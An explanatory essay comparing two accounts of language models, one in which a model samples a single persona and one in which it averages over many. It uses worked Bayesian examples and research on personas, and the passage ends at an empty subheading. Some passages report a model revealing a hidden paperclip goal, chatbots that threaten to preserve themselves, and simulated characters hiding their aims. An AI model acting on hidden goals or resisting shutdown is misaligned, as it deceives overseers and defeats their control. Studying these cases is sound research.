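# Do Language Models Sample One Hypothesis or Average over Many?

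## What a language model predicts, and what counts as a hypothesis

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The text usually leaves open who or what produced it. A line such as "Is it safe to go outside?" could open a disaster novel, a thread on a weather forum or a test for a chatbot, and each would continue differently. Researchers describe what a model does with that uncertainty in two main ways. In one, the model behaves as if it had picked a single source at random and followed it to the end. In the other, it blends the predictions of all the sources that still fit the text. The difference affects whether there is a fixed answer when a chatbot hosts a guessing game, and what an investigator should look for when a chatbot deceives someone.

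### Tokens and the sampling loop

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-word prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In this toy example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match words, but a twelve-word German title in the textbook becomes 27 tokens. The probability a model gives to a next token is written P(next token | text so far), where the bar means "given".

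That is only a table of probabilities, so a program has to run a loop to produce text. It draws one token at random according to the table, appends the token to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model to get the next table. It repeats this until it draws a marker that ends the text. In the textbook's example, the program draws "all", and the next table gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The model processes the drawn tokens in the same way as the words the user typed, and the program keeps no record of its earlier draws except the tokens themselves.

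A setting called the temperature changes the draws without changing the network. The network produces a raw score for each token, and the program can divide every score by the temperature before a function called softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, so "temperature zero" means always choosing that token. The calculations below assume temperature 1, where the draws follow the model's own probabilities.

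### The simulator view

In September 2022, a writer using the name Janus published the essay *Simulators* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Earlier writers had often pictured advanced AI as an agent, a system with its own goal. Janus had spent many hours generating text with OpenAI's GPT-3 and found that this picture fit it poorly. The model could write as a character with one aim in one text and as a character with the opposite aim in another. It could also write a scene where both characters appeared and one lost.

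Janus proposed calling such a model a simulator and the characters it generates simulacra, and compared the simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern both a student who passes an exam and a student who fails it, and we attribute the failure to the student rather than to the laws. In the same way, a wrong answer from GPT-3 may reflect the character that the prompt has set up, and a different prompt may produce a character who answers correctly. As Janus wrote, "'GPT' is not the text which writes itself." Most simulacra are now called personas, meaning speakers with traits, knowledge and aims. In these terms, a language model is a general predictor that can generate many personas and is identical with none of them.

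*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) later applied the idea to commercial chatbots. Developers start with a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and then put it through post-training, which rewards helpful and accurate replies in dialogues. On their account, the base model has learned a range of personas, and post-training refines one kind, the Assistant, which is the character that speaks in the chatbot's turns. Marks, Lindsey and Olah say the general idea is not new and credit several predecessors, including Janus.

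This leaves open whether one persona or many lie behind a given reply. A simulator could run one character at a time, or it could keep many in play until the text rules some out. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, take the second view. They describe a "superposition" of simulacra, meaning a probability distribution over the characters consistent with the text so far. The term comes from Janus, and the argument doesn't depend on its meaning in physics. Janus uses "simulator" for the rule that the network has learned, while Shanahan and colleagues also include the sampling loop and the user interface.

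### Hypotheses and their weights

To compare these pictures precisely, we need to define the hypotheses the model might pick or blend. *Geometric exploration arithmetic exploitation*, a forum essay on decision-making, defines a hypothesis about an environment as a function from the history so far to a probability distribution over what comes next. The same definition works for text, where a hypothesis is a candidate account of what is producing the text that is specific enough to determine the probabilities of the next token.

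A hypothesis can be about a task rather than a person, such as "Each line translates the one before into French." It can also cover several people. Marks and colleagues had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that David wants the same job. Predicting that text requires some account of Linda, David and the implied author, so a single hypothesis about where the story comes from has to cover all three. A hypothesis can also leave plenty to chance, because it determines only how likely each possible next token is.

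Suppose two personas are consistent with a prompt. Persona A answers "yes" to any question with probability 0.9, and persona B with probability 0.1. Given the prompt, A has weight 0.7 and B has weight 0.3.

These are prior weights: the probability of each hypothesis before the next piece of text arrives. (They are also what remains after the prompt has done its work, so whether a weight counts as prior or posterior depends on where one starts reading.) Once some text x has come in, Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight of a hypothesis h:

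P(h | x) = P(h) × P(x | h) / Σ P(h′) × P(x | h′)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. A hypothesis's posterior weight is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the text, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. After a single "yes", this product is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for A and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for B, so A's posterior weight is 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.955. A single "no" would have lowered A's weight to about 0.206.

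Averaging over hypotheses means predicting the next token with every hypothesis's prediction, weighted by its posterior:

P(next token | x) = Σ P(h | x) × P(next token | x, h)

Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for the first answer. If that answer is "yes", the weights shift toward A, and the probability of a second "yes" rises to about 0.864.

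Sampling one hypothesis means drawing h\* once from P(h | x), then drawing every later token from P(next token | x, h\*). Here the program picks A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise, and answers as the one it picked for the rest of the conversation.

People sometimes call this second procedure Thompson sampling, which is close but wrong. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, trace that method to a 1933 proposal for dividing experimental effort between two options in clinical trials. It is a rule for making decisions, and each round goes as follows:

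draw h\* from P(h | x), then take the action a that maximises E[reward | a, h\*]

E stands for the expected value. After seeing the outcome, the decision-maker updates the posterior and draws again for the next round. The method is meant to encourage exploration. Russo and colleagues give an example in which three actions have been tried 1,000, 1,000 and 5 times, with 600, 400 and 2 successes. Thompson sampling then picks the first action with probability about 0.82 and the second almost never. It picks the third with probability about 0.18, because five trials leave a fair chance that the third is the best.

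Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis and takes the best action under it, whereas a program that draws a persona and imitates it doesn't search for a best action. Say a program earns a point for guessing the speaker's next answer correctly. Under Thompson sampling, it guesses "yes" whenever it draws A and "no" whenever it draws B, so it guesses "yes" with probability 0.7, which is also the probability that "yes" is the better guess. For this reason, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) gives "probability matching" as another name for the method. A program that imitates the persona it draws answers "yes" with probability 0.66, because A answers "no" one time in ten and B answers "yes" one time in ten. The imitator also keeps its persona, whereas Thompson sampling would draw again.

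### Three questions that people run together

The claim that a model "averages over personas" could be about the network's internal computation, the probabilities it assigns to the next token, or the complete texts produced by sampling one token after another. Testing the claim for one of these may not settle it for the others.

A network that gives the averaged probabilities in the example might contain one quantity that tracks A and another that tracks B, but it need not. The odds of A against B start at 7 to 3, and each "yes" multiplies them by nine while each "no" divides them by nine, so the number of yeses minus the number of noes is enough to work out every prediction. A network that kept this count and had no representation of any persona would give exactly the same probabilities. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether simulacra exist as representations inside the network,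 and they offer superposition as a vocabulary for describing behaviour. Finding out whether such representations exist requires examining the network's internal activity.

The next-token probabilities are easier to observe, because a researcher with access to the model can read them off. Pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, also acts on them directly. For each token in the training text, the model incurs a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Suppose that 66 in every 100 training texts that begin like the example prompt continue with "yes" and the other 34 continue with "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.66 then has an average loss of about 0.64, using natural logarithms. A model that commits to persona A and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.85, because its loss is high on the 34 texts that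 continue with "no". Janus makes the general point that this loss favours a spread of probabilities where the text does not determine the next token. The argument applies to base models. Post-training can reward particular replies, and a reward for the preferred answer does not push the model to match frequencies in this way.

However, a single next-token probability is rather weak evidence about hypotheses. The same 0.66 could come from one persona, C, that answers "yes" 66 percent of the time. After a first "yes", the probability of another stays at 0.66 for C but rises to 0.864 for the blend of A and B. *Posterior Sampling via Autoregressive Generation* (2024) identifies a related mistake in work that uses sequence models to make decisions. Some researchers had used the uncertainty in one-step predictions to guide exploration, as though it were uncertainty about the underlying quantity.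 The paper's remedy is to have the model generate a long run of outcomes and average them. In the example, a long enough run would contain either about 90 percent or about 10 percent yeses, so taking its average would amount to drawing A or B.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so one can equally well view a language model as assigning probabilities to entire texts, as Heintz (2026) points out in a university lecture. A model that averages over A and B blends them at every step, yet nearly every transcript it produces reads as the work of one persona or the other, because the model takes its earlier answers into account. Over ten questions, some 93 percent of its transcripts contain at least eight yeses or at most two, and only about 5 percent contain six or seven. Someone thinking token by token might instead expect a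 speaker who wavers, answering "yes" about two times in three. A program that ignored its own earlier answers would behave that way, and 49 percent of its transcripts would contain six or seven yeses. Sampling one persona at the start gives the same percentages as averaging, since at temperature 1 the two procedures produce any given text with equal probability.

Janus complained of a "type-confusion" in how people talked about GPT. People named the network when they were concerned with the behaviour of a loop that calls it repeatedly. Much of the disagreement over sampling and averaging comes from the same confusion, so it helps to identify which of the three questions each position answers.

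Shanahan and colleagues hold the averaging view, on which a model keeps every persona that fits the text so far, weighted by how well it fits, and never picks one. On the one-persona view, a particular persona is in place from early in a conversation and speaks throughout. This is a stronger claim than that of Marks and colleagues, who explicitly do not assert that a model has a single persona consistent across contexts. On the third view, neither description fits because the network holds no fixed list of personas to pick from or average over. Janus had already doubted that a prompt selects an agent from a ready-made set, since the prompt changes with every token the loop appends.

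## The view that a model averages over many personas

The first argument for the averaging view comes from pre-training. In the example of personas A and B, a model that gives the averaged probability has a lower expected loss than one that uses only A's prediction. The table below shows each model's loss separately for text written by A and by B. It also includes a model that picks A or B at random and gives only that persona's prediction.

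| How the model predicts | Loss on A's texts | Loss on B's texts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As A would (0.9) | 0.33 | 2.08 | 0.85 |
| As a randomly drawn persona would (0.9 or 0.1) | 0.85 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| By weighted average (0.66) | 0.48 | 1.01 | 0.64 |

Predicting as A does 0.16 better than averaging over the two personas on A's texts but 1.07 worse on B's texts, which make up three in ten, so averaging does better overall. Drawing a persona at random does worst because it often picks the wrong author. Pre-training therefore pushes the network to combine both personas in one table of probabilities.

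Statisticians call a loss function a proper scoring rule if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. Log loss is one. If "yes" has a true probability of p and the model gives it q, the expected loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, and the curve rises on both sides of that point. Many other losses do not have their minimum there. If the loss were one minus the probability given to the correct token, the model would do best by giving "yes" a probability of 1, and B would have no influence on the table.

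Averaging also adds little loss over long texts. The averaged probability of a whole text x is at least P(B) × P(x | B), since B's contribution is one term of the sum. If B is the author, the averaging model's total loss on a text of any length is therefore at most log(1/0.3), or about 1.2, higher than that of a model that predicted as B from the start. If a model instead keeps predicting as A would, it incurs an extra loss of 1.76 on average with every answer B gives, or nearly 18 over ten answers.

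The argument reasonably assumes that the training texts come from many sources. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, calls base models "Human–Language Mixture Models" because hundreds of millions of people wrote the text they learn from. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) formalizes a similar assumption: each document has a hidden context, drawn once, that affects the probability of every word. Someone who reads only the last few words of a scene set in a bar lacks that context and might expect a three-course menu next. On this account, each document comes from sampling one hypothesis, but a reader who can't see the hidden context should predict the text by averaging over the possibilities.

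The argument also assumes that training gets close to the minimum loss. The mathematics identifies the best table of probabilities but doesn't guarantee that a particular network finds it.

### A distribution over characters

Shanahan and colleagues apply the averaging idea to chatbots and recommend switching between two metaphors. The simpler one is that a chatbot plays a character. They think this is useful but can mislead, because it suggests an actor who has studied the part in advance. They compare a chatbot built on a base model to a performer in improvised theatre, because it starts from a short description of its part, which the conversation then extends or overwrites. The second metaphor is that the chatbot is a superposition of characters, meaning a probability distribution over them, and that it "refines that distribution as the dialogue progresses". At any moment, only a tiny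 fraction of the possible characters have a probability well above zero.

Shanahan and colleagues give an example about self-preservation. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that it is under threat, and it replies in the voice of a character who wants to survive. It may be unclear what survival would mean for that character. One character would protect the servers, another would protect the process that serves all current users, and a third would care only about the instance in this conversation. Shanahan and colleagues hold that all of these remain possible until the chatbot writes something that rules some out. If they are right, there is no fact yet about which character the chatbot is playing.

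*Large Language Models*, a later overview of Shanahan's own research, bases the superposition on the randomness of sampling. But randomness alone does not support the averaging view. Persona C, who answers "yes" 66 percent of the time, also produces conversations that branch in different directions, with the same speaker in all of them. To support the averaging view, the branches must differ on something that a single speaker would already have settled.

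### Twenty Questions

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of Twenty Questions as an example. A player asks a chatbot to "think of an object without saying what it is" and then tries to identify the object with yes-or-no questions. A human host would choose an object and stick to it. They argue that the chatbot doesn't choose an object but gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and that each answer rules out some of the remaining objects.

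Suppose a small version of the game has only four possible objects: a horse and a violin, with weights of 0.3 each, and a hammer and a bicycle, with weights of 0.2 each. The player first asks whether people made the object. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the combined weight of the violin, the hammer and the bicycle. The program draws "yes", which rules out the horse. The player then asks whether the object has wheels. "No" has a probability of 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. The program draws "no", which rules out the bicycle and leaves the violin with a weight of 0.6 and the hammer with 0.4. The player gives up and asks for the answer, and the program draws "violin".

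Now the player regenerates the last reply. The earlier conversation is unchanged, but four times in ten the chatbot will name the hammer, which fits the earlier answers just as well. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot could not have chosen an object at the start, because then it would name the same one every time.

This inference is sound because the sampling loop carries forward only the tokens, so any choice the network had made would have to be recoverable from the transcript. A human host, by contrast, can remember a violin without writing it down. The network also always computes the same table of probabilities from the same transcript. If that table gives the violin 0.6 and the hammer 0.4, the transcript has not fixed the object.

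The reverse inference is weaker. If the chatbot said "violin" every time, it might have settled on the violin early, but the questions might also have ruled out every other object, or the violin might be a very common choice. Shanahan and colleagues present the game as a thought experiment and report no trials, although researchers have since run experiments on hidden choices.

A footnote in their paper limits the claim to choices that aren't written down. The chatbot could record its object in an internal monologue that the user doesn't see, or in coded form in the visible conversation. The object would then be part of the text, and regenerated answers could agree. This exception matters more now that many chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply. A choice recorded in that reasoning can last as long as the reasoning stays in the text that the model reads.

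Shanahan and colleagues then extend the argument from objects to characters, saying that the chatbot never settles on a single role, just as it never settles on an object. The comparison is reasonable, but answers in the game rule objects out completely, while most remarks only make a character less likely. In the two-persona example, a "no" reduces A's weight from 0.7 to about 0.21 but does not rule A out. If a long prompt gives one character 99.9 percent of the weight, several characters still remain, but this makes almost no practical difference.

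None of this requires the network to represent objects or characters internally, and Shanahan and colleagues don't claim that it does. A network could keep track of the two constraints, "made by people" and "no wheels", and find a matching object only when the player asks for one.

### Predicting a reply and giving one

One argument from the online forums where the simulator view developed separates the network from the sampling loop even more sharply. On this argument, the network predicts what the next reply will be but never gives one. Each hypothesis describes someone writing a reply, and the table of probabilities combines what all of those people might write.

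The model treats each token that the program draws as evidence. If the program draws "yes", A's weight rises to 0.955, just as it would if a real author had written the word. As the text grows, the model can put nearly all its weight on an author who doesn't exist. The drawn text may also start to look unlike anything a person would write, which adds weight to the hypothesis that a language model produced it.

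With ordinary training text, only the reader is uncertain about who is writing. One person wrote a given forum comment and knew who they were from the first word, even if a reader needs three sentences to recognise them. A good predictor therefore shouldn't expect the writer to change halfway through.

A base model therefore has no incentive to keep its text ambiguous, because averaging over personas doesn't create a preference for phrases that suit all of them. Suppose A and B sometimes answer "it depends", A in 1 percent of cases and B in 3 percent. The averaged probability is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.016. A weighted average can't exceed its largest component, so an averaging model never hedges more than its most evasive persona would. Raising "it depends" to 20 percent would keep both personas plausible for longer, but it would increase the loss on nearly every training text, because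 nearly all of them contain a plain answer. Some texts are deliberately ambiguous, such as a detective story whose narrator hides their own guilt, and a good model should predict that ambiguity.

Post-training can change this incentive. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer cautious, noncommittal ones, training will make such answers more likely. Evasive replies from a commercial chatbot are therefore poor evidence that it is averaging over personas.

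### Personas as parts of a mixture

A commenter on Bostock's (2025) forum post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* stated the view more compactly. Bostock had fine-tuned a small GPT model on harmless answers about excrement and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often. The commenter explained this by describing a model as a mixture distribution over personas, with its output "marginalized over the personas", and fine-tuning as something like a Bayesian update of the personas' weights. The commenter thought that another participant, Sean Herrington, had described basically the same dynamic in different terms.

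This is the averaging formula in different terms. A mixture distribution is a weighted sum of simpler distributions, and marginalising over personas means adding up their weighted predictions.

The commenter trusted this general picture more than any particular account of how a network implements it, and compared it to the Go-playing program AlphaGo. We can be sure that AlphaGo plays well while doubting every explanation of how it picks its moves. But the mixture claim is harder to check than AlphaGo's strength, which anyone can confirm by watching it win. Any distribution over texts can be described as a mixture, because each complete text can count as its own hypothesis. The claim is informative only if a manageable number of recognisable personas can account for a model's predictions across many different prompts.

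In another forum discussion, *What is a good mathematical framing for ‘personas’?*, a contributor suggests a helpful test for whether personas are distinct. The contributor treats personas as different sources of text in the training data and counts them as distinct only if telling them apart lowers perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error that rises and falls with log loss. A and B easily pass, because knowing which of them wrote the text cuts the expected loss from 0.64 to 0.33. Sources that are not people, such as Wikipedia articles and automated processes, can also pass. This led another participant to object that the link between a document's origin and a model's goals, beliefs and values is still not fully worked out. A distinction can be very useful for predicting text but of little use for predicting what a chatbot will try to do.

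### What the view predicts

The averaging view makes numerical predictions. When the text leaves the choice between A and B open, the probability of "yes" should lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and it should change after each answer according to Bayes' rule. If the network had already picked a persona and used only that persona's predictions, the probability would be 0.1 or 0.9 from the start. It is hard to find cases where researchers know the weights well enough to check these figures.

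Shanahan and colleagues also predict that regenerating a false answer will produce very different versions if the chatbot is making something up, but the same mistake each time if it is playing an honest person with outdated information. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup should keep naming France as champions. This fits the averaging view but does little to distinguish it, because a single persona who didn't know the answer and guessed would also give varying answers.

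Twenty Questions gives a cleaner comparison. Suppose a researcher takes the game with four objects, stops it just before the chatbot names its object, and regenerates that answer 100 times. The averaging view predicts about 60 violins and 40 hammers. If the chatbot had chosen an object earlier, all 100 answers should be the same. Playing 100 new games would not distinguish these possibilities, because a chatbot that secretly picks an object in each game would also give different answers across games. The researcher has to regenerate the answer from the same transcript, which is called a fork test.

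The same test works for personas. Suppose a conversation fits both a doctor and a worried parent, and a researcher branches it many times, each time asking what the speaker does for a living. The averaging view predicts that the answers will differ across branches, roughly in proportion to the personas' weights, and that each branch will then stay consistent with its own answer. If one persona was already in place, the branches should agree. Agreement is less informative when training has already settled the answer. *The persona selection model* describes conversations with a chatbot as conversations with the Assistant, and post-training could give that character nearly all the weight. Every branch would then claim to be the same helpful assistant on either view, so the test needs questions that both the prompt and the training have left open.

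## The view that one persona speaks in each conversation

A chatbot's replies in a conversation usually read as if one speaker wrote them all, with the same manner and opinions throughout. The one-persona view has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the chatbot already has a particular persona before it writes its first word. In the weak version, the persona need not be fixed in advance, but the finished conversation reads as the work of a single persona. Most arguments for the view support only the weak version.

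### What the persona selection model claims

*The persona selection model* makes the most developed case for this view. On this account, pre-training gives a model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then updates the probabilities of these hypotheses roughly as Bayes' rule would. Each training example pairs a user's message with a reply, and raises the probability of hypotheses on which the Assistant would reply that way. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting a chatbot's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

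Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses Hamlet in its short statement of *The persona selection model* to show that we can discuss a character's goals and beliefs although the character isn't real. The comparison also helps to classify mistakes. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the number to send readers a coded message. Only something like the coded message would count against the theory, because it serves a purpose other than portraying the character. Marks and colleagues think that chatbots' odd errors, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", mostly reflect what the model doesn't know.

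Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from replies that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reply with an unfinished sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, a cliché of stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits traits from humans and fictional AIs in the pre-training text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) supports the same conclusion with internal measurements. Simple classifiers could detect emotional content in the activity of base models as well as in that of their post-trained versions, so post-training had not created that encoding. These results concern where the Assistant's traits come from, but they don't show that only one persona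 speaks in each conversation, because a network could reuse what it learned about emotion whether it voiced one persona or several.

Marks and colleagues also argue that adapting a persona is the easiest way for a network to fit its post-training. Nearly all the training examples are dialogues whose replies a helpful, knowledgeable person could have written, and the base model can already imitate such people. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different vertebrates. They are less sure that the argument will hold as post-training grows.

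The theory has explicit limits. It allows that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling software tools, and that a chatbot can fall out of character, as some have done when users asked them to repeat one word many times. It leaves open whether the network has goals of its own, apart from the Assistant's. Most importantly here, it holds that post-training leaves a distribution over Assistants, and that both the conversation and random sampling affect which one appears. For instance, a prompt containing many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests makes an Assistant that complies with everything more likely.

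The theory is therefore compatible with averaging at the level of single tokens. *R²A* (2026), a paper on steering personas, puts it into a formula:

P(output | x, p) = ∫ P(z | x, p) × P(output | x, z) dz

Here x is the task and the conversation so far, p is a description of the desired persona, and z is a persona state. The integral sums over a continuous range of these states, so the formula's value is an average over every z. One can also read the formula as describing a model that selects one z and then writes the entire output as that persona. In the two-persona example, the probability of two "yes" answers is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.57. A contributes 0.567 of this, so a reader can attribute such a transcript to A with 99.5 percent confidence even if the model never chose A. *R²A* presents the formula as a description of behaviour and doesn't require the network to have separate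 parts for selecting a persona and voicing it.

The forum essay *LLMs roleplay characters* describes the theory more strongly than Marks and colleagues do. In its version, post-training teaches a model to attribute all its text to "a single persona". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instead treats a single persona as something developers still have to build, and describes the usual assistant as "a random mix of inherited pretraining personas". Its method inserts moral reflections in the desired persona's voice into pre-training documents, with a special marker before each one to signal the change of speaker. Post-training then attaches the assistant to that persona. The paper uses the "random mix" to motivate its method and didn't measure it, but the description shows that some researchers who want a single persona don't assume that ordinary training provides one.

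### One author behind each voice

Although the internet as a whole contains contradictions, a single document is mostly consistent because its author had one set of beliefs when writing it. Each voice in a dialogue usually belongs to one person, so a good predictor keeps each voice consistent.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this argument on a toy encyclopedia. One type of author believed a set of propositions, a second believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and then sampled new articles from it. Of the new articles, 31 percent were consistent with the first type of author, 33 percent with the second, and 36 percent only with the third. These shares closely matched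 the training data, in which the three types were equally common.

A simple classifier could also identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98 percent accuracy. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state for articles by the first type, and the network produced that type's propositions 89 percent of the time. An experimenter can thus impose a persona before the first word, but the network did not start with one without this intervention.

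The toy authors differ more sharply than real ones, so Andreas also cites a 2017 experiment on 82 million Amazon reviews. Researchers trained a network only to predict the text of the reviews, and it developed a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. On film reviews, the unit predicted positive or negative ratings with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing its value controlled the tone of the reviews the network generated.

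Andreas explicitly holds the weak version. A language model "does not begin with a commitment" to any set of beliefs, and sampling each token adds information about the speaker to the text. But the effect on the text that follows is the same as if a speaker had been there from the start.

Language models don't always maintain a consistent speaker. A GPT-3 model that Andreas tested wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she had always made it for them as a child. Later models still make such errors. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed it in its written reasoning, denied it in its answer, and then corrected itself. Their best guess is that the model combined two incompatible expectations about the Assistant: that it knows arithmetic, and that it says "no" to questions that look like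 tricks. If so, some of that mixture was visible in the response itself.

### How fast the weight settles

A few sentences can leave almost all the weight on one persona, even if the model never picks one. The table shows how quickly this happens in the two-persona example when every answer is "yes".

| Answers so far | Weight of A | Probability that the next answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.66 |
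| One "yes" | 0.955 | 0.864 |
| Two "yes" | 0.995 | 0.896 |
| Three "yes" | 0.9994 | 0.8995 |

After three "yes" answers, ignoring B and predicting as A gives a probability of 0.9, which is off by less than 0.001. Three "no" answers would instead give B a weight of 0.997. Ordinary prose can identify the persona faster because every token is evidence. If each token in a fifty-token reply is 1.2 times as likely under one persona as under the other, the reply shifts the odds by a factor of about 9,000.

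How quickly the weight shifts to one persona depends on how differently the personas write. If A answered "yes" 55 percent of the time and B 45 percent, it would typically take about 300 of A's answers to raise A's weight to 0.999, compared with three or four in the original example. Two personas that would have written the same text so far keep the same relative weights, however long the conversation gets.

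Experiments suggest that a prompt can determine some traits almost completely. *Stable Personas* (2026) had language models play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms and scored the symptoms in repeated, independent conversations. The assigned persona accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between conversations with the same set-up accounted for only about 7 percent. The 7 percent looks small partly because the assigned personas were so far apart. The prompt also specified the trait that the researchers measured.

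*PICon* (2026) found much less stability in some systems. The researchers asked persona chatbots basic questions about themselves, then asked again in new sessions. On a consistency scale where 1 is best, DeepPersona scored 0.92, the commercial service Character.ai 0.55, and Consistent LLM 0.31. When the researchers shuffled the questions and set the temperature to zero, Consistent LLM fell to 0.15. There is no random sampling at temperature zero, so the order of the questions must have affected the answers. A persona whose details were fixed before the first question would have given the same answers in any order.

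A persona may not last even after a model has settled into it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models stayed close to the Assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing but drifted away from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

### Predicting a conversation from its character

Predicting a chatbot's behaviour from a single persona is also much simpler than predicting it from a network with billions of parameters. Keeling and Street (2026) use this in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* to argue that the characters in chatbot conversations exist and have minds. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", which is a pattern that can be described more efficiently than by listing every detail of the underlying system. Dennett also holds that something has beliefs and desires if attributing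 them to it predicts its behaviour well.

Their test case is a game of Dungeons & Dragons between two people, one playing a ruthless queen and the other a bard. Knowing that the queen dislikes bards helps predict what happens. But the two players' minds explain the game more simply than four minds would, so Keeling and Street deny that the queen and the bard have minds of their own. They reject the parallel explanation for chatbots, that a mind in the language model plays a mindless character.

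The philosopher Jonathan Birch considers the lasting character an illusion, because each step of a conversation is processed separately, and one step might run in Vancouver and the next in Virginia. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the exchange between the user and the model. The text of the conversation records that exchange, so the character can survive a change of machine. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly identifies the thing we talk to as a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation.

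These positions need only the weak version, because a character that arises during a conversation doesn't have to exist before it. A single persona predicts almost as well as the full average only once the text has ruled out most other personas, so the argument from prediction also gets stronger as the conversation goes on.

### Sampling a possible world

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a July 2022 forum essay that builds on Janus's ideas, had earlier applied the same view to entire worlds. It describes a trained model as "posterior sampling over all possible universes". On this view, if the prompt introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike, the model continues with text from a world where the asteroid is coming, and the text reflects whatever else would be different in that world.

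The essay also says the model uses a weighted distribution over likely worlds, and suggests imagining only the most likely one as a simplification. These descriptions differ. If world A had 70 percent of the weight and world B had 30 percent, sampling would produce A in 70 percent of conversations, while always taking the most likely world would produce A in all of them.

The essay argues that such models may be safer than systems that optimise for a goal, because a prompt selects outcomes by how likely they are rather than by how well they achieve a goal. A request for a lot of paperclips should produce a story about someone buying them from a shop, not about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. The hope was that a model could simulate a superhuman researcher who could work on AI safety.

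This inference doesn't depend on whether the model samples one world or averages over many. Either way, a dangerous world with a weight of one in a thousand supplies about one conversation in a thousand. The inference does require the prompt to describe something fairly ordinary, and no training document was written by a superhuman researcher. The essay warns that a simulated character might hide its aims until it could affect the real world, and that some predictions, such as a forecast that a share price will fall, can be self-fulfilling. A commenter added that describing a brilliant researcher in a prompt doesn't make that researcher a fact in the model's picture of the world, because many kinds of writer could begin a text that way. Post-training weakens the inference further when it rewards successful outcomes rather than likely ones.

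### Before the first word

Any persona in place before the model samples its first token must be the same each time someone reruns the prompt, which limits what the strong version can mean. If a prompt leads to persona A in seven conversations out of ten and persona B in the other three, the model can't have settled on either before it began writing. The strong version can hold where the prompt and the training put nearly all the weight on one persona. It could also hold if the network always used the likeliest persona, but pre-training penalises that.

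Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, come closest to evidence of an early persona. They gave Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, questions that invite common misconceptions. They then used a classifier to predict whether each answer would be truthful from the model's activity while it processed the question. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was about 65 percent, better than chance. Its predictions were best after the model had processed the entire question, and no better than chance on the instructions before it. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model infers a truthful or untruthful persona from the question and answers accordingly.

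A second experiment supports the idea that the network tracks groups of authors. Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic by four invented authors. When two of the authors were usually right about every operation and the other two usually wrong, a classifier could predict whether the network's answers would be correct, even for operations the classifier hadn't seen. The classifier predicted less well when each author was right about different operations, so that no group was truthful in general.

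But the Alpaca experiment can't show that the model had committed to a persona. The researchers always chose the most likely token, so each question determined its answer. A model that gave 60 percent of the weight to an untruthful persona and 40 percent to a truthful one could also have produced the same false answer every time, and a classifier could have learned to predict that answer.

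## The view that neither description fits

The view that a model averages over personas and the view that it follows one both rely on a definite set of personas, each with a weight. Several writers doubt this. Some argue that the set depends on how we describe the model, others that predicting text differs from simulating the people who wrote it, and others that post-training adds something to the network that isn't a persona.

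### One predictor, many mixtures

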